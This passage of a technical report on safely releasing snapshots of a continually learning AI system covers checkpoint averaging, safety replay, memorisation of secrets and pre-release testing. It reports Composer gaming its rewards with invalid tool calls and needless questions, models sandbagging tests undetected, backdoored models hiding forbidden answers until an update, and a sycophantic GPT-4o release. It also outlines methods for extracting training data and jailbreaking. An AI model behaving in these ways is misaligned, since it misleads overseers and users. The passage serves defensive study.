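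Averaging and lowering the learning rate are closely related, as Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show. Suppose a developer averages three checkpoints equally, and u₁ and u₂ are the total changes that training subtracted between the first and second and between the second and third. The checkpoints are θ₀, θ₀ − u₁ and θ₀ − u₁ − u₂, and their average is

θ₀ − ⅔u₁ − ⅓u₂.

The average contains two-thirds of the first change and one-third of the second, as if the learning rate had been falling. A developer can also choose the average to imitate a particular decay. To imitate one that scales k successive changes by w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₖ, the developer gives the last checkpoint a share of wₖ, each earlier checkpoint j a share of wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁, and the starting point a share of 1 − w₁. The imitation is only approximate, because in a real decay the weights follow a different path and the later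 gradients differ.

Tian and colleagues tested this on a model with 16.3 billion parameters that had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They trained it on 400 billion more tokens, once with a decay and once at the constant rate with averaging. The best average scored 63.95 across a range of benchmarks, against 62.67 for the best decayed checkpoint. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the two methods performed about equally well. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) reports that replacing the decay entirely with averaging gave consistently worse results on AlgoPerf, a set of standard training tasks, even after heavy tuning.

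Developers of released models tend to combine checkpoint averaging with learning-rate decay. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports averaging recent checkpoints to estimate the model's quality without running decay branches. The averages scored clearly higher than single checkpoints while the learning rate was constant, and the gap mostly closed once the decay began. The base model taken forward was still an average of checkpoints, spanning 500 billion tokens of training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that averages the last six checkpoints, with more weight on the recent ones, and outperforms each of them.

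Averaging checkpoints is a good way to get a decent candidate the same day, but a decay branch is safer for a major release. An average is also a new set of weights, so the developer has to test it from the beginning, however much is known about the original checkpoints.

### Restoring safety training on the branch

Learning from harmless material can severely weaken a system's refusals. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), about 2% of jailbreaks, requests meant to get around safety training, succeeded against several models. After further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, between 20% and 60% succeeded. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept the rate at about 2%.

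This method, called replay, is a standard defence against catastrophic forgetting. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared it with several alternatives. They trained Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, and then trained it on 5,000 school maths problems. Afterwards it complied with 66.0% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% with Dark Experience Replay, the best all-round form of replay.

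Dark Experience Replay stores a small set B of harmful prompts together with z, the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. Later training then minimises

(error on the new task) + λ · (average over B of ‖f(x) − z‖²),

where f(x) stands for the current model's scores on a stored prompt x. The second term grows whenever the model's reaction to a harmful prompt moves away from the safe model's, and λ sets how much that counts. A set of 250 prompts, 5% of the size of the maths data, was enough.

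The method also worked when a tenth of the new data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers, which is closer to what hostile users might feed a live system. Compliance was 76.7% without replay and 2.3% with it. When the share rose to three-tenths, compliance was 84.8% without replay and 4.8% with it. But the model's maths score fell from 22.4% to 20.8% in the one-tenth case, and it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% without replay.

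Both studies used replay during the later learning, so they are strong evidence for running replay inside the live system, but weaker evidence for using it to repair a copy after months without it. Alssum and colleagues also tested a method that is applied afterwards. For each weight, it keeps either the change from safety training or the change from the new task, whichever is larger. On the maths task, this reduced compliance only to 16.0%. A developer whose live system has lost much of its caution should therefore probably give the branch a full round of safety training, then use replay to keep later steps from undoing it. The last approved snapshot could supply the stored scores.

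Besides refusal of harmful requests, a developer wants to preserve the effects of character training, which tries to give a model lasting values and traits, often from a written description. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests, without testing the idea, that developers might require character training throughout deployment, with a small amount before each daily redeployment. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) considers it unclear whether character training survives later reinforcement learning, and cites work in which a small share of conflicting data erased its effects. If the effects do fade, there is reason to repeat the training, but the developer would need to measure how quickly they fade to know whether a little each day is enough. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* provides some encouraging evidence, as replaying safety examples restored most of its models'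 performance on tests of values as well as their resistance to jailbreaks.

### Choosing among the candidates

By this point the developer may have several branches, some averages and several raw checkpoints. If the developer tests them all and releases the one with the highest score, that score will overstate how well the released snapshot performs.

Suppose that 20 candidates are equally good and that each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Some candidate will be lucky, and the developer will pick it. For n candidates with normally distributed errors, the winner's average luck is

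n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ its cumulative form. This comes to 0.85 points for 3 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 20 candidates, the developer would announce a gain of nearly 2 points that doesn't exist.

An error of 1 point is realistic. A model that gets 80% of questions right has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/N) on a test of N questions, which is 1 point when N is 1,600. If all the candidates are tested on the same questions, they share part of the error. The shared part doesn't affect which one is chosen, so choosing the highest scorer inflates its score less.

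If the candidates differ in true quality, choosing the highest scorer helps, though less than the scores suggest. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest scorer of 20 will score about 2.6 points above the average candidate, and on average half of that lead will reflect better quality.

The remedy is to retest the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over, so the new score is right on average. But if the developer rejects the winner and works down the list until a candidate passes, those questions have also shaped the choice, and the passing score is as suspect as the winner's original score. The same applies to safety tests as to tests of ability, so the candidate with the fewest harmful answers is probably less safe than it looks.

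Some published comparisons have this weakness. Tian and colleagues report a 1.3-point lead for averaging, but they compared the best checkpoint from each method and tried various window lengths for the averages. The Nemotron developers tried three windows at each point and kept the best. Both comparisons probably make averaging look slightly better than it is, though neither result is necessarily wrong.

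Other developers have been more careful. The LLM-jp-4 team used its test scores during training only to track progress and evaluated the finished models separately. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a team that first chose the checkpoint it would release if it did no averaging, then tested whether any average beat it. The average of all 13 checkpoints from the final stretch of training ranked best, with small gains. Choosing a default in advance means that a lucky score has to be large to change the decision.

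### How Cursor ships from a running loop

Cursor began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and in 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company retrains Tab on the suggestions that users accept and reject.

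In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted the ones it made at a 28% higher rate.

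In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' work with the current checkpoint. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and the trainer adjusts all the weights. Cursor then runs its test suites on the new version to look for significant regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which leaves less than that for testing.

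Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With the improved version, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often and waited 10.3% less time for an answer. Cursor doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error, so the two smaller changes are hard to judge.

Neither post mentions a decay branch or averaging, and there is a good reason to skip both. The training method Cursor uses for Tab needs data from the weights it is about to update. If users worked with a decayed or averaged copy, their reactions would be less informative about the weights still in training. A company whose live system learns from its own staff can give outsiders such a copy without this problem, because it doesn't need their reactions.

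Composer also learned to exploit its rewards, which is called reward hacking. The model acts on a user's computer, for instance to read a file, by issuing commands called tool calls. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples, but doesn't explain how it noticed the problem.

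The other hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more of them, and the share of responses with edits began to drop steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

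Reward hacks also appeared while a later model was training on artificial tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes, for example, exercises in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a piece of third-party software. Staff found and diagnosed these cases with the help of AI monitoring agents.

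Few developers have described a process this fast. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain called their approach unusual because most other providers train on fixed data sets or paid workers' labels and release a new model every few months. Software such as Miles makes the technical part easier to copy. It can load checkpoints onto separate machines and test them while training continues, and it links each result to the right checkpoint and training step, even if the test finishes several steps later.

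A snapshot of Composer taken while its editing rate was falling would have kept asking needless questions. Safety training on the branch wouldn't have targeted the habit, and a test suite that scores only finished code might have missed it. Before choosing a checkpoint, a developer should therefore plot how often the live system edits, asks questions, refuses and fails over the weeks before the cut-off, and take an earlier checkpoint if any of these rates changes for no known reason.

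## Checking whether the snapshot has learned secrets

A snapshot can pass every test of ability and behaviour and still contain a customer's password. An ordinary model can contain secrets too, but its developer assembles most of the training data in advance, largely from the public web, and can filter it. A live system trains on work as it comes in. After six months, CodeBot may have learned from customers' code, the company's own source code, unpublished research, and the engineers' debugging sessions on the filters that protect CodeBot. A leak from those sessions would help outsiders get past the filters on the snapshot they are using.

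Google already keeps some models in-house that it trained on internal engineering data. *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose'* (Langley, 2024, Business Insider) describes a coding model that only employees could use. According to leaked documents, Goose was a "descendant of Gemini" trained on 25 years of the company's engineering work. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) relays a later report by The Information that Google plans more internal coding models trained on its private code, and that it can't release such models publicly. Google confirms that it trains models on logs of its engineers' work, including code reviews and copy-paste actions. None of these sources describes a model that keeps learning, so there is still no public example of a company checking a snapshot of one for secrets.

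Releasing the weights can expose secrets from the training data even if the data itself is withheld. *TRAP* (2026), a study of privacy in fine-tuned language models, points out that the weights contain the memorised values.

### How training stores a secret

A model has memorised something if a person can get it back out of the weights. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) showed that a small network can memorise a secret from a single sentence. The researchers added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a network on the result. When they typed the sentence up to the first few digits of the number, the network supplied the rest. The network had only about 600,000 parameters, too few to memorise the whole data set, and the researchers had stopped training before it began to overfit.

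To measure memorisation, they used canaries, made-up secrets that testers plant in the training data. After training, the testers list every value the canary could have had and rank the values by how probable the model finds them. Then

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

One canary was "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion possible nine-digit strings, and the trained model ranked the right one first, so the exposure was log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits. Each halving of the rank adds one bit. At rank 1,000, the exposure would have been about 20 bits, and a number the model has never seen typically has an exposure of about 1 bit.

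Exposure measures how much the model helps somebody who is looking for the secret, not how likely an ordinary user is to stumble on it. In the same experiment, the model's most likely first digit was 0, but the canary's was 2, so a user who simply let the model finish the sentence would have got the wrong number.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, which finishes sentences in emails and learns from the emails of millions of users. They planted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times among a billion word sequences. A canary planted once left no measurable trace, while one planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which puts it in the top thousandth of the candidates but still far from first. A secret that comes up once in a very large learning stream may therefore be fairly safe, and the main concern is secrets that come up often or in a small stream.

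### What recent measurements add

A model's weights have more than enough room to store a secret. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that also holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes, while a random 12-character password takes about 79 bits. Models in the study memorised their data until they reached capacity. When trained on still more data, they memorised less of it and generalised more.

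How much a model memorises a text depends heavily on how often the text is repeated and how much other data the model is trained on. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair differed only in that one was also trained on planted texts, such as invented biographies, repeated up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than one trained on 100 billion. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for an attacker who knew most of a person's details to infer the missing one almost every time. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

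Wei and colleagues trained further models on paraphrases of the biographies, and the personal details were still recoverable. With many repetitions, an attacker who knew only a person's name could extract more from the larger model if it had been trained on paraphrases than if it had been trained on exact copies. A launch plan reaches a live system in a similar form, through dozens of differently worded emails and meeting notes. The developer therefore has to ask the snapshot about the plan as well as search its answers for sentences from the documents.

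A model's average rate of memorisation can hide the worst cases. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that the open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised roughly 0.6% of the passages in a large collection of books, but effectively all of *1984*. Counting only exact copies also misses some memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of a passage that the model had no measurable chance of reproducing word for word, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small differences.

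Safeguards around a commercial product don't necessarily stop a model from reproducing its training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 with plain requests, though most of their attempts on other books yielded 10% or less. Such a famous book probably appears in the training data many times, so these figures are weak evidence of how much could be recovered from a document that a live system saw twice.

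### Planting canaries in the learning stream

Canaries must be in the learning stream before the snapshot's cut-off, so a developer must start planting them months before it plans to release the snapshot. It must also keep some similar codes out of the stream as controls. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues found at OpenAI that the results depend heavily on how this is done (*Unmasking the Secret Code*, 2026).

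In one experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Some training examples also contained a made-up customer with a four-digit reference code, which the model had to repeat in its answer. With 10,000 possible codes, the maximum exposure was log₂(10,000), or 13.3. When the code was visible in the question during training, the model learned to copy it, and the median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions. When the team blanked out the code in the question but left it in the answer, the model had to memorize it, and the median exposure reached the maximum after 16 repetitions.

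If a filter on the learning stream removes a password from the user's message but misses it in the system's reply, the system could memorise a password it would otherwise have harmlessly copied from the message. This is also a reason to plant some canaries that are visible earlier in the conversation and some that are not, because almost any model would look safe in a test that used only visible codes.

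Timing also changed the results. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.7 for canaries with eight copies in the first fifth of training and 13.3 for those with eight copies in the last fifth. With a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve, the medians were 8.8 for the early canaries and 1.3 for the late ones. A live system probably resembles the constant-rate case, so its most recent secrets are likely to be its most exposed. The falling-rate results also suggest that lowering the rate on a branch before release won't remove what the live system has already learned, because the small final steps leave most of it in place.

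A canary's exposure also depends on how often the other canaries appear. Canaries planted four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary in the run appeared four times, and 13.3 when some of the others appeared more often. This makes it hard to set a number of repetitions below which a secret is safe.

Some secrets may be recoverable even when a test recovers no canaries. Suppose a developer plants 64 canaries, the number in the bank experiment, and can't recover any. If real secrets behave like canaries, up to 4.6% of them could still be recoverable at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.954⁶⁴ is about 0.05. In a learning stream with 10,000 secrets, that would be up to 460. Planting thousands of canaries would narrow the range, but they would also disturb one another's readings. Schwarzschild and colleagues advise testing with codes visible, hidden and swapped for others,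 at several points in training, and reporting exposure alongside the number of codes the model produces. They studied only fine-tuning on example answers, so the same numbers may not hold for a system that learns from rewards.

For secrets it already knows about, the company can test directly. It can rank a real access key among random strings of the same format, exactly as with a canary. A product plan has no such list of alternatives. *TRAP* handles this by comparing two models that had the same kind of training on different halves of the data. If s is a sensitive passage that only the first model saw, the measure is

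log p₁(s) − log p₂(s).

Comparing the two models cancels out whatever both could have guessed from general knowledge, so a large remaining difference suggests memorisation. A developer could use a snapshot from before the plan existed as the second model, but the comparison would be rougher because much else will have changed between the two.

Some secrets go undetected by all these tests and surface later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, trained six small models on the email addresses of people in the Enron archive, then on unrelated text until the models gave fewer of the addresses when asked. Further fine-tuning without any genuine addresses raised the share of recoverable addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points. In a matched comparison, the share rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had once learned the addresses, but didn't rise in one that hadn't. The effect was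 much weaker for random pairings, which suggests that passwords may be less likely to resurface this way. If customers will be able to fine-tune the snapshot, the developer should fine-tune a copy first and then repeat the canary tests.

### What two snapshots reveal together

Repeated releases carry a risk that a single release does not, because outsiders can compare each new snapshot with the previous one, and the differences come from what the live system learned in between.

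Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates-Leak* that changes in a model's outputs after an update can reveal what it learned from. They tested small classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They gave the versions before and after an update the same 100 inputs, and trained a second network to infer the update's contents from the changes in the outputs. When the update was a single example, the network identified its category correctly 96% of the time for photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy was 97% for New York location data and 68% for handwritten digits. With 100 examples in the update, it identified the most common category of photograph 29% of the time, nearly three times the rate of guessing. These updates were very small, and the attacker had data similar to the original training data. A live system that learns from a million conversations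 between snapshots would be far harder to attack.

Language models gave away more than categories. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, scored a phrase t₁ … tₙ by how much more probable each word became after the update:

score = Σ [p_new(tᵢ) − p_old(tᵢ)],

where each probability takes the earlier words of the phrase into account. A five-word phrase can score at most 5. The team planted five-word canaries, trained one model with them and one without, and searched for the phrases with the highest scores. Some canaries came out on top even when they made up only one in a million tokens of the training data.

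The researchers also tested real text. They trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, and an updated version on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about the Middle East. The sentence "Turkey searched an American plane" appeared six times in the newsgroup and never on Reddit. Starting from the word "Turkey", a search that compared the two versions ranked this sentence second. The same search on the updated version alone didn't rank it in the top 10,000. When the added newsgroup was about ice hockey, the top phrases included "Minnesota North Stars playoff". Many high-scoring phrases never appeared in the added messages but still revealed their subject, which may itself be what a company wants to keep secret. If everything that has become more probable since the last CodeBot snapshot concerns a certain kind of chip, competitors can guess what the company is building.

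Adding harmless public data to the update hardly helped. One canary's score was 3.04 both without the extra data and when the team doubled the training data this way. Training on public data *after* the canary reduced the score from 3.27 to 0.26. Leakage also fell when outsiders could see only the new version's few most probable next words, rather than the probabilities of all words. A company that offers its snapshots as an online service can impose this limit, but anyone who downloads the weights can see all the probabilities.

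Newer work shows that removing a secret from a model can make it easier to recover for someone who also has the original model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, trained a model on a set of texts, then trained a replacement from the same starting point on all but a tenth of them. They measured how often someone who knew the first half of a removed text could recover the exact second half. With Phi-1.5, a small open model, the rate was 0.4% using the replacement alone, 10.1% using the original alone and 22.4% using both. With the larger Llama 2, the figures were 1.3%, 38.4% and 43.8%. Although the replacement was never trained on the removed texts, comparing it with the original helped outsiders recover them.

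*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives a small example of why checking each release separately can't rule this out. Suppose the secret x is a string of bits, 1010. The first release is a random string z, say 0110. The second is z ⊕ x, which flips each bit of z wherever x has a 1, and gives 1100. Each release on its own is pure noise, but anyone who holds both can recover the secret by computing 0110 ⊕ 1100 = 1010. Real snapshots are far less tidy, but the example shows that a set of versions can be unsafe even if each version passed its test.

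The developer can address this by making the comparison before outsiders are able to. This means scoring a list of sensitive phrases and topics on the new snapshot and comparing the scores with those from every earlier snapshot that outsiders may still have, and from the public base model if the live system was built from one. *TRACE* (2026), another study of leaks between versions, notes that providers often keep old versions for rollback, auditing and debugging.

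### The remedies and where they fail

The safest course is to keep secrets out of the data the system learns from. Software can recognise access keys and card numbers by their format, and a company can exclude whole projects, such as work on its own safeguards. But software can't recognise unpublished ideas this way, and learning from the excluded projects may be what makes the system useful to staff. The company can instead let the system look up such material in an external store, and leave that store out of the release. This only works if the company doesn't train the system on the sessions in which it used the material.

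A company that wants the system to learn from confidential work can put that learning in a separate adapter and leave the adapter out of the snapshot. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of at least 2 bits per parameter on one small model. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could store about 250,000 random passwords. This separation fails if the trainer mistakenly uses a confidential session to update the shared weights, or if answers the system gives with the adapter attached are later used to train the rest of the system. Outsiders also don't get any useful skills the system learned from the confidential work.

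Differential privacy is the only remedy here with a mathematical guarantee. A training method F is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible results,

Pr(F(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(F(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

When the differential privacy parameters ε and δ are small, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without any given record, so the model can't reveal much about that record. Developers keep these parameters small by limiting how far any single record can move the weights and adding random noise to each update.

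The guarantee covers one record, but a company's secrets are rarely in just one. For k records, ε becomes kε. With ε = 0.5, a single record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.6. For a secret in 50 records, the bound is e²⁵, or about 70 billion, which gives no protection. Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee. If the same record is used in the training behind ten releases, each with ε = 0.5, the factors multiply to e⁵, or about 150. Later releases don't weaken the guarantee further for a record that the trainer used only once, but a live system tends to receive data about the same projects and people every week.

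Differential privacy also reduces accuracy. In tests by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, it practically erased the canary, whose score fell from 3.94 to 0.002 or less. But the network's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 12% with ε = 5, and to 13% with ε = 111. Large modern models may lose less accuracy, but a guarantee strong enough to hide everything in an update would still prevent the new model from being much better than the old one. Differential privacy is therefore well suited to protecting individual users among millions, but not to hiding what a whole company is working on.

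Unlearning tries to remove a secret from a model that already has it. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) warns that ordinary fine-tuning often suppresses the output without removing the knowledge. The suppression can itself be a clue, for example if the model gives a stock refusal whenever somebody mentions a certain customer. Some methods do more than suppress the output. Li and colleagues found that the dormant email addresses in their study became much harder to recover after explicit unlearning. Unlearning is less risky before a release than after one, because the comparison that Wu and colleagues exploited only works if outsiders have a version that contains the secret.

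A developer can instead go back to a checkpoint from before the secret arrived and retrain on a cleaned record. This removes the secret from the new weights if the data record is complete and the developer knows when the secret first came in. The secret can return if the later data includes the contaminated system's own answers. The developer also has to pay for the training again, and if it has already released a contaminated snapshot, comparing it with the clean one may help people find the secret.

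### Training a new model on the learner's answers

The last remedy is distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns from the outputs of the old one, the teacher. The student never sees the teacher's data, but it can still pick up some of what the teacher memorised. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students memorised less than half as much of the training data as models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Students that learned from the teacher's written text picked up 2.7 times as many of the examples peculiar to the teacher as students that learned from its probabilities for each next token.

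Several studies still found leaks. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher that recites its training data exposes the student to that data. Preventing recitation isn't enough, because *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows, mostly with small models and artificial data, that a student can learn memorised facts missing from its own training examples through the probabilities the teacher gives to both right and wrong answers. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025), an attacker who saw only the student could tell which private records the teacher had trained on, with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar leak when the student writes the text and a teacher with access to private records corrects it.

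Behaviour can also leak through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a teacher model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them. Misaligned behaviour passed to students in the same way. This happened only when the teacher and student shared the same base model, which matters here because the natural way to build the student would be to start from the live system's base model.

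The traits in these experiments were simple and the mechanism is unclear, as Nature Asia noted when Nature published the study in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method of training adapters. If that is right, a student whose weights all change might be immune. Nobody has shown that number sequences can transmit a password. Still, the finding means that a developer can't certify a student by reading its training data. If a live system has learned too much to be cleaned, a reasonable last resort is to train a student with a different base on filtered text, then test it for canaries like any other candidate.

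### Deciding, and when waiting helps

No test can show that a snapshot contains no secrets, so the decision has to start from what the live system learned and how much harm a leak would do. A workable rule would be to release a snapshot only if all of these hold:

1. The company has changed every password and key in the learning stream before the cut-off.
2. For every other secret there, it has either set a date after which a leak would do little harm, and waited until then, or gone back to a checkpoint from before the secret arrived.
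3. Canaries of several designs score no higher than the controls, also after fine-tuning if customers will be able to fine-tune the snapshot.
4. A comparison with each earlier snapshot that outsiders may hold reveals no sensitive phrase or topic.

This advice is looser than the original, which was never to share a model that has accumulated secrets. The original would block the release of a snapshot even if the only secret it had learned was an expired password. For permanent secrets, the two are equally strict. A low canary score isn't enough to justify releasing a model trained on patients' records, because a mistake couldn't be undone.

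| Secret | Does waiting help? |
|---|---|
| Password or access key | Hardly; changing it works at once |
| Product plan | Yes, until the product is announced or dropped |
| Unpublished research | Yes, until publication, though some methods stay secret for years |
| Details of the safeguards | Only once the company has replaced them |
| Customer's source code | Seldom; some of it stays in use for decades |
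| Medical record | No |

Waiting to release a snapshot makes a leak less harmful but no less likely, because a frozen snapshot doesn't forget. Forgetting requires further training. Wei and colleagues found that a model no longer showed any memory of texts it had seen only in the first quarter of its training, while texts from the last quarter were the easiest to recover. A company can use this by ending a confidential project, keeping all mention of it out of the learning stream for some months, and taking the snapshot from a later checkpoint. If staff keep discussing the project with the live system, it will keep relearning the information. The experiments with the Enron addresses suggest that, even after a long period without any mention, a secret nobody can find today may become recoverable when a customer fine-tunes the model.

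## Testing the snapshot's abilities and behaviour

A snapshot that holds no secrets can still help somebody build a weapon, flatter its users or delete their files. The developer has to test the finished copy for these faults, with the same filters, tools and system prompt that outsiders will get. Large developers already run most of the necessary tests before a release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, covers misuse (weapons, hacking and manipulation), the safeguards against it, loss of control, and alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers intend.

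It makes sense to test a snapshot in a similar order, starting with dangerous abilities, because they determine how strong the refusals and filters need to be. A developer who releases snapshots regularly will also want to know which earlier test results still apply. The answers below are proposals, not established practice.

| Test | Can the developer reuse the previous snapshot's result? |
|---|---|
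| Dangerous abilities | Yes if the ability was present, no if it was absent |
| Refusals | No, but the old attacks are worth repeating |
| Honesty and sycophancy | Only as a baseline |
| Behaviour as an agent | Only as a baseline, and only with the same tools |
| Poisoned learning data | Yes for the search of older data, no for tests of the weights |
| Outside testing | No, but old findings suggest where to look |

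### Why a pass doesn't carry over

The live system has kept learning since the previous snapshot, so the old snapshot's answers can't guarantee how the system behaves now. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman and colleagues prove this for any set of forbidden answers and any update data. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide until its next update has no fixed limit and can grow in proportion to the model's spare parameters. When they trained adapters of four sizes to hide random strings until an update, the number of hidden strings rose roughly in line with adapter size.

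Other behaviours besides refusals also broke in their sabotaged models. Versions of Llama 3.2 and Mistral revealed none of a set of private facts about invented authors, then revealed all of them after one harmless training step. The same kind of step made a sabotaged Llama model answer trivia questions dishonestly, and its accuracy fell from 55% to 6%. A developer can't solve the problem with a bigger fixed test, because a saboteur who knows the questions can train the model to pass it.

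These flaws were deliberate, but the researchers think milder versions, such as a failure after many harmless updates, may occur naturally. That possibility alone justifies fresh tests, since a live system goes through many updates between snapshots.

A customer who fine-tunes a snapshot makes a kind of update that the developer's tests don't cover, so the approval should apply only to the unmodified snapshot. Before offering fine-tuning, the developer can fine-tune several copies, each on a different kind of data that customers are likely to use, and repeat the safety tests on each copy. Several kinds are needed because a hidden flaw may appear after training on some data but not on other data. A developer who runs the fine-tuning as a service can also test each customer's version before switching it on. If customers download the weights, they can fine-tune the snapshot and use the result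 without the developer testing it.

### Dangerous abilities and refusals

Tests of dangerous abilities measure how much a model can help with tasks such as making a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Testers try to draw out as much of the ability as they can, because a model that refuses to help may still be able to. The developer should assume that the new snapshot can do anything dangerous that the previous one could. The live system may also have learned new dangerous abilities since the previous snapshot, as CodeBot did from its conversations with security researchers.

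A model can also score low on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, to sandbag in some tests, the model was able to avoid detection. Those tests don't show that it would sandbag without being told to. But a developer should be suspicious if a live system that keeps improving at programming suddenly gets worse at finding security holes.

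To test refusals, OpenAI checks each new model for regressions by trying jailbreaks that worked in earlier testing periods. It then uses its latest automated attackers to search for new jailbreaks that expose unknown weaknesses. The old jailbreaks are less informative if transcripts of them have entered the learning stream. Testers also need to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a snapshot that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful ones.

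### How a sycophantic GPT-4o passed its review

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its shorter account from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. GPT-4o didn't keep learning after release, but a live system that learns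 from its users depends on the same kind of feedback.

OpenAI's offline tests, which use stored questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in its release process measured it. The company weighed the users' approval against the experts' unease and decided to release the new version.

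The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured users' approval, which the training had already rewarded. Any snapshot of a system that learns from users' reactions has this problem. Cursor's A/B test of Composer, for example, counted dissatisfied messages from the same kinds of users whose reactions had trained the model. A useful test has to measure something the training didn't reward. To test for sycophancy, testers can ask for an opinion on the same business plan twice, once as its proud author and once as a sceptical investor, and check whether the verdict changes. They should do this with both a full and an empty memory, because OpenAI saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse.

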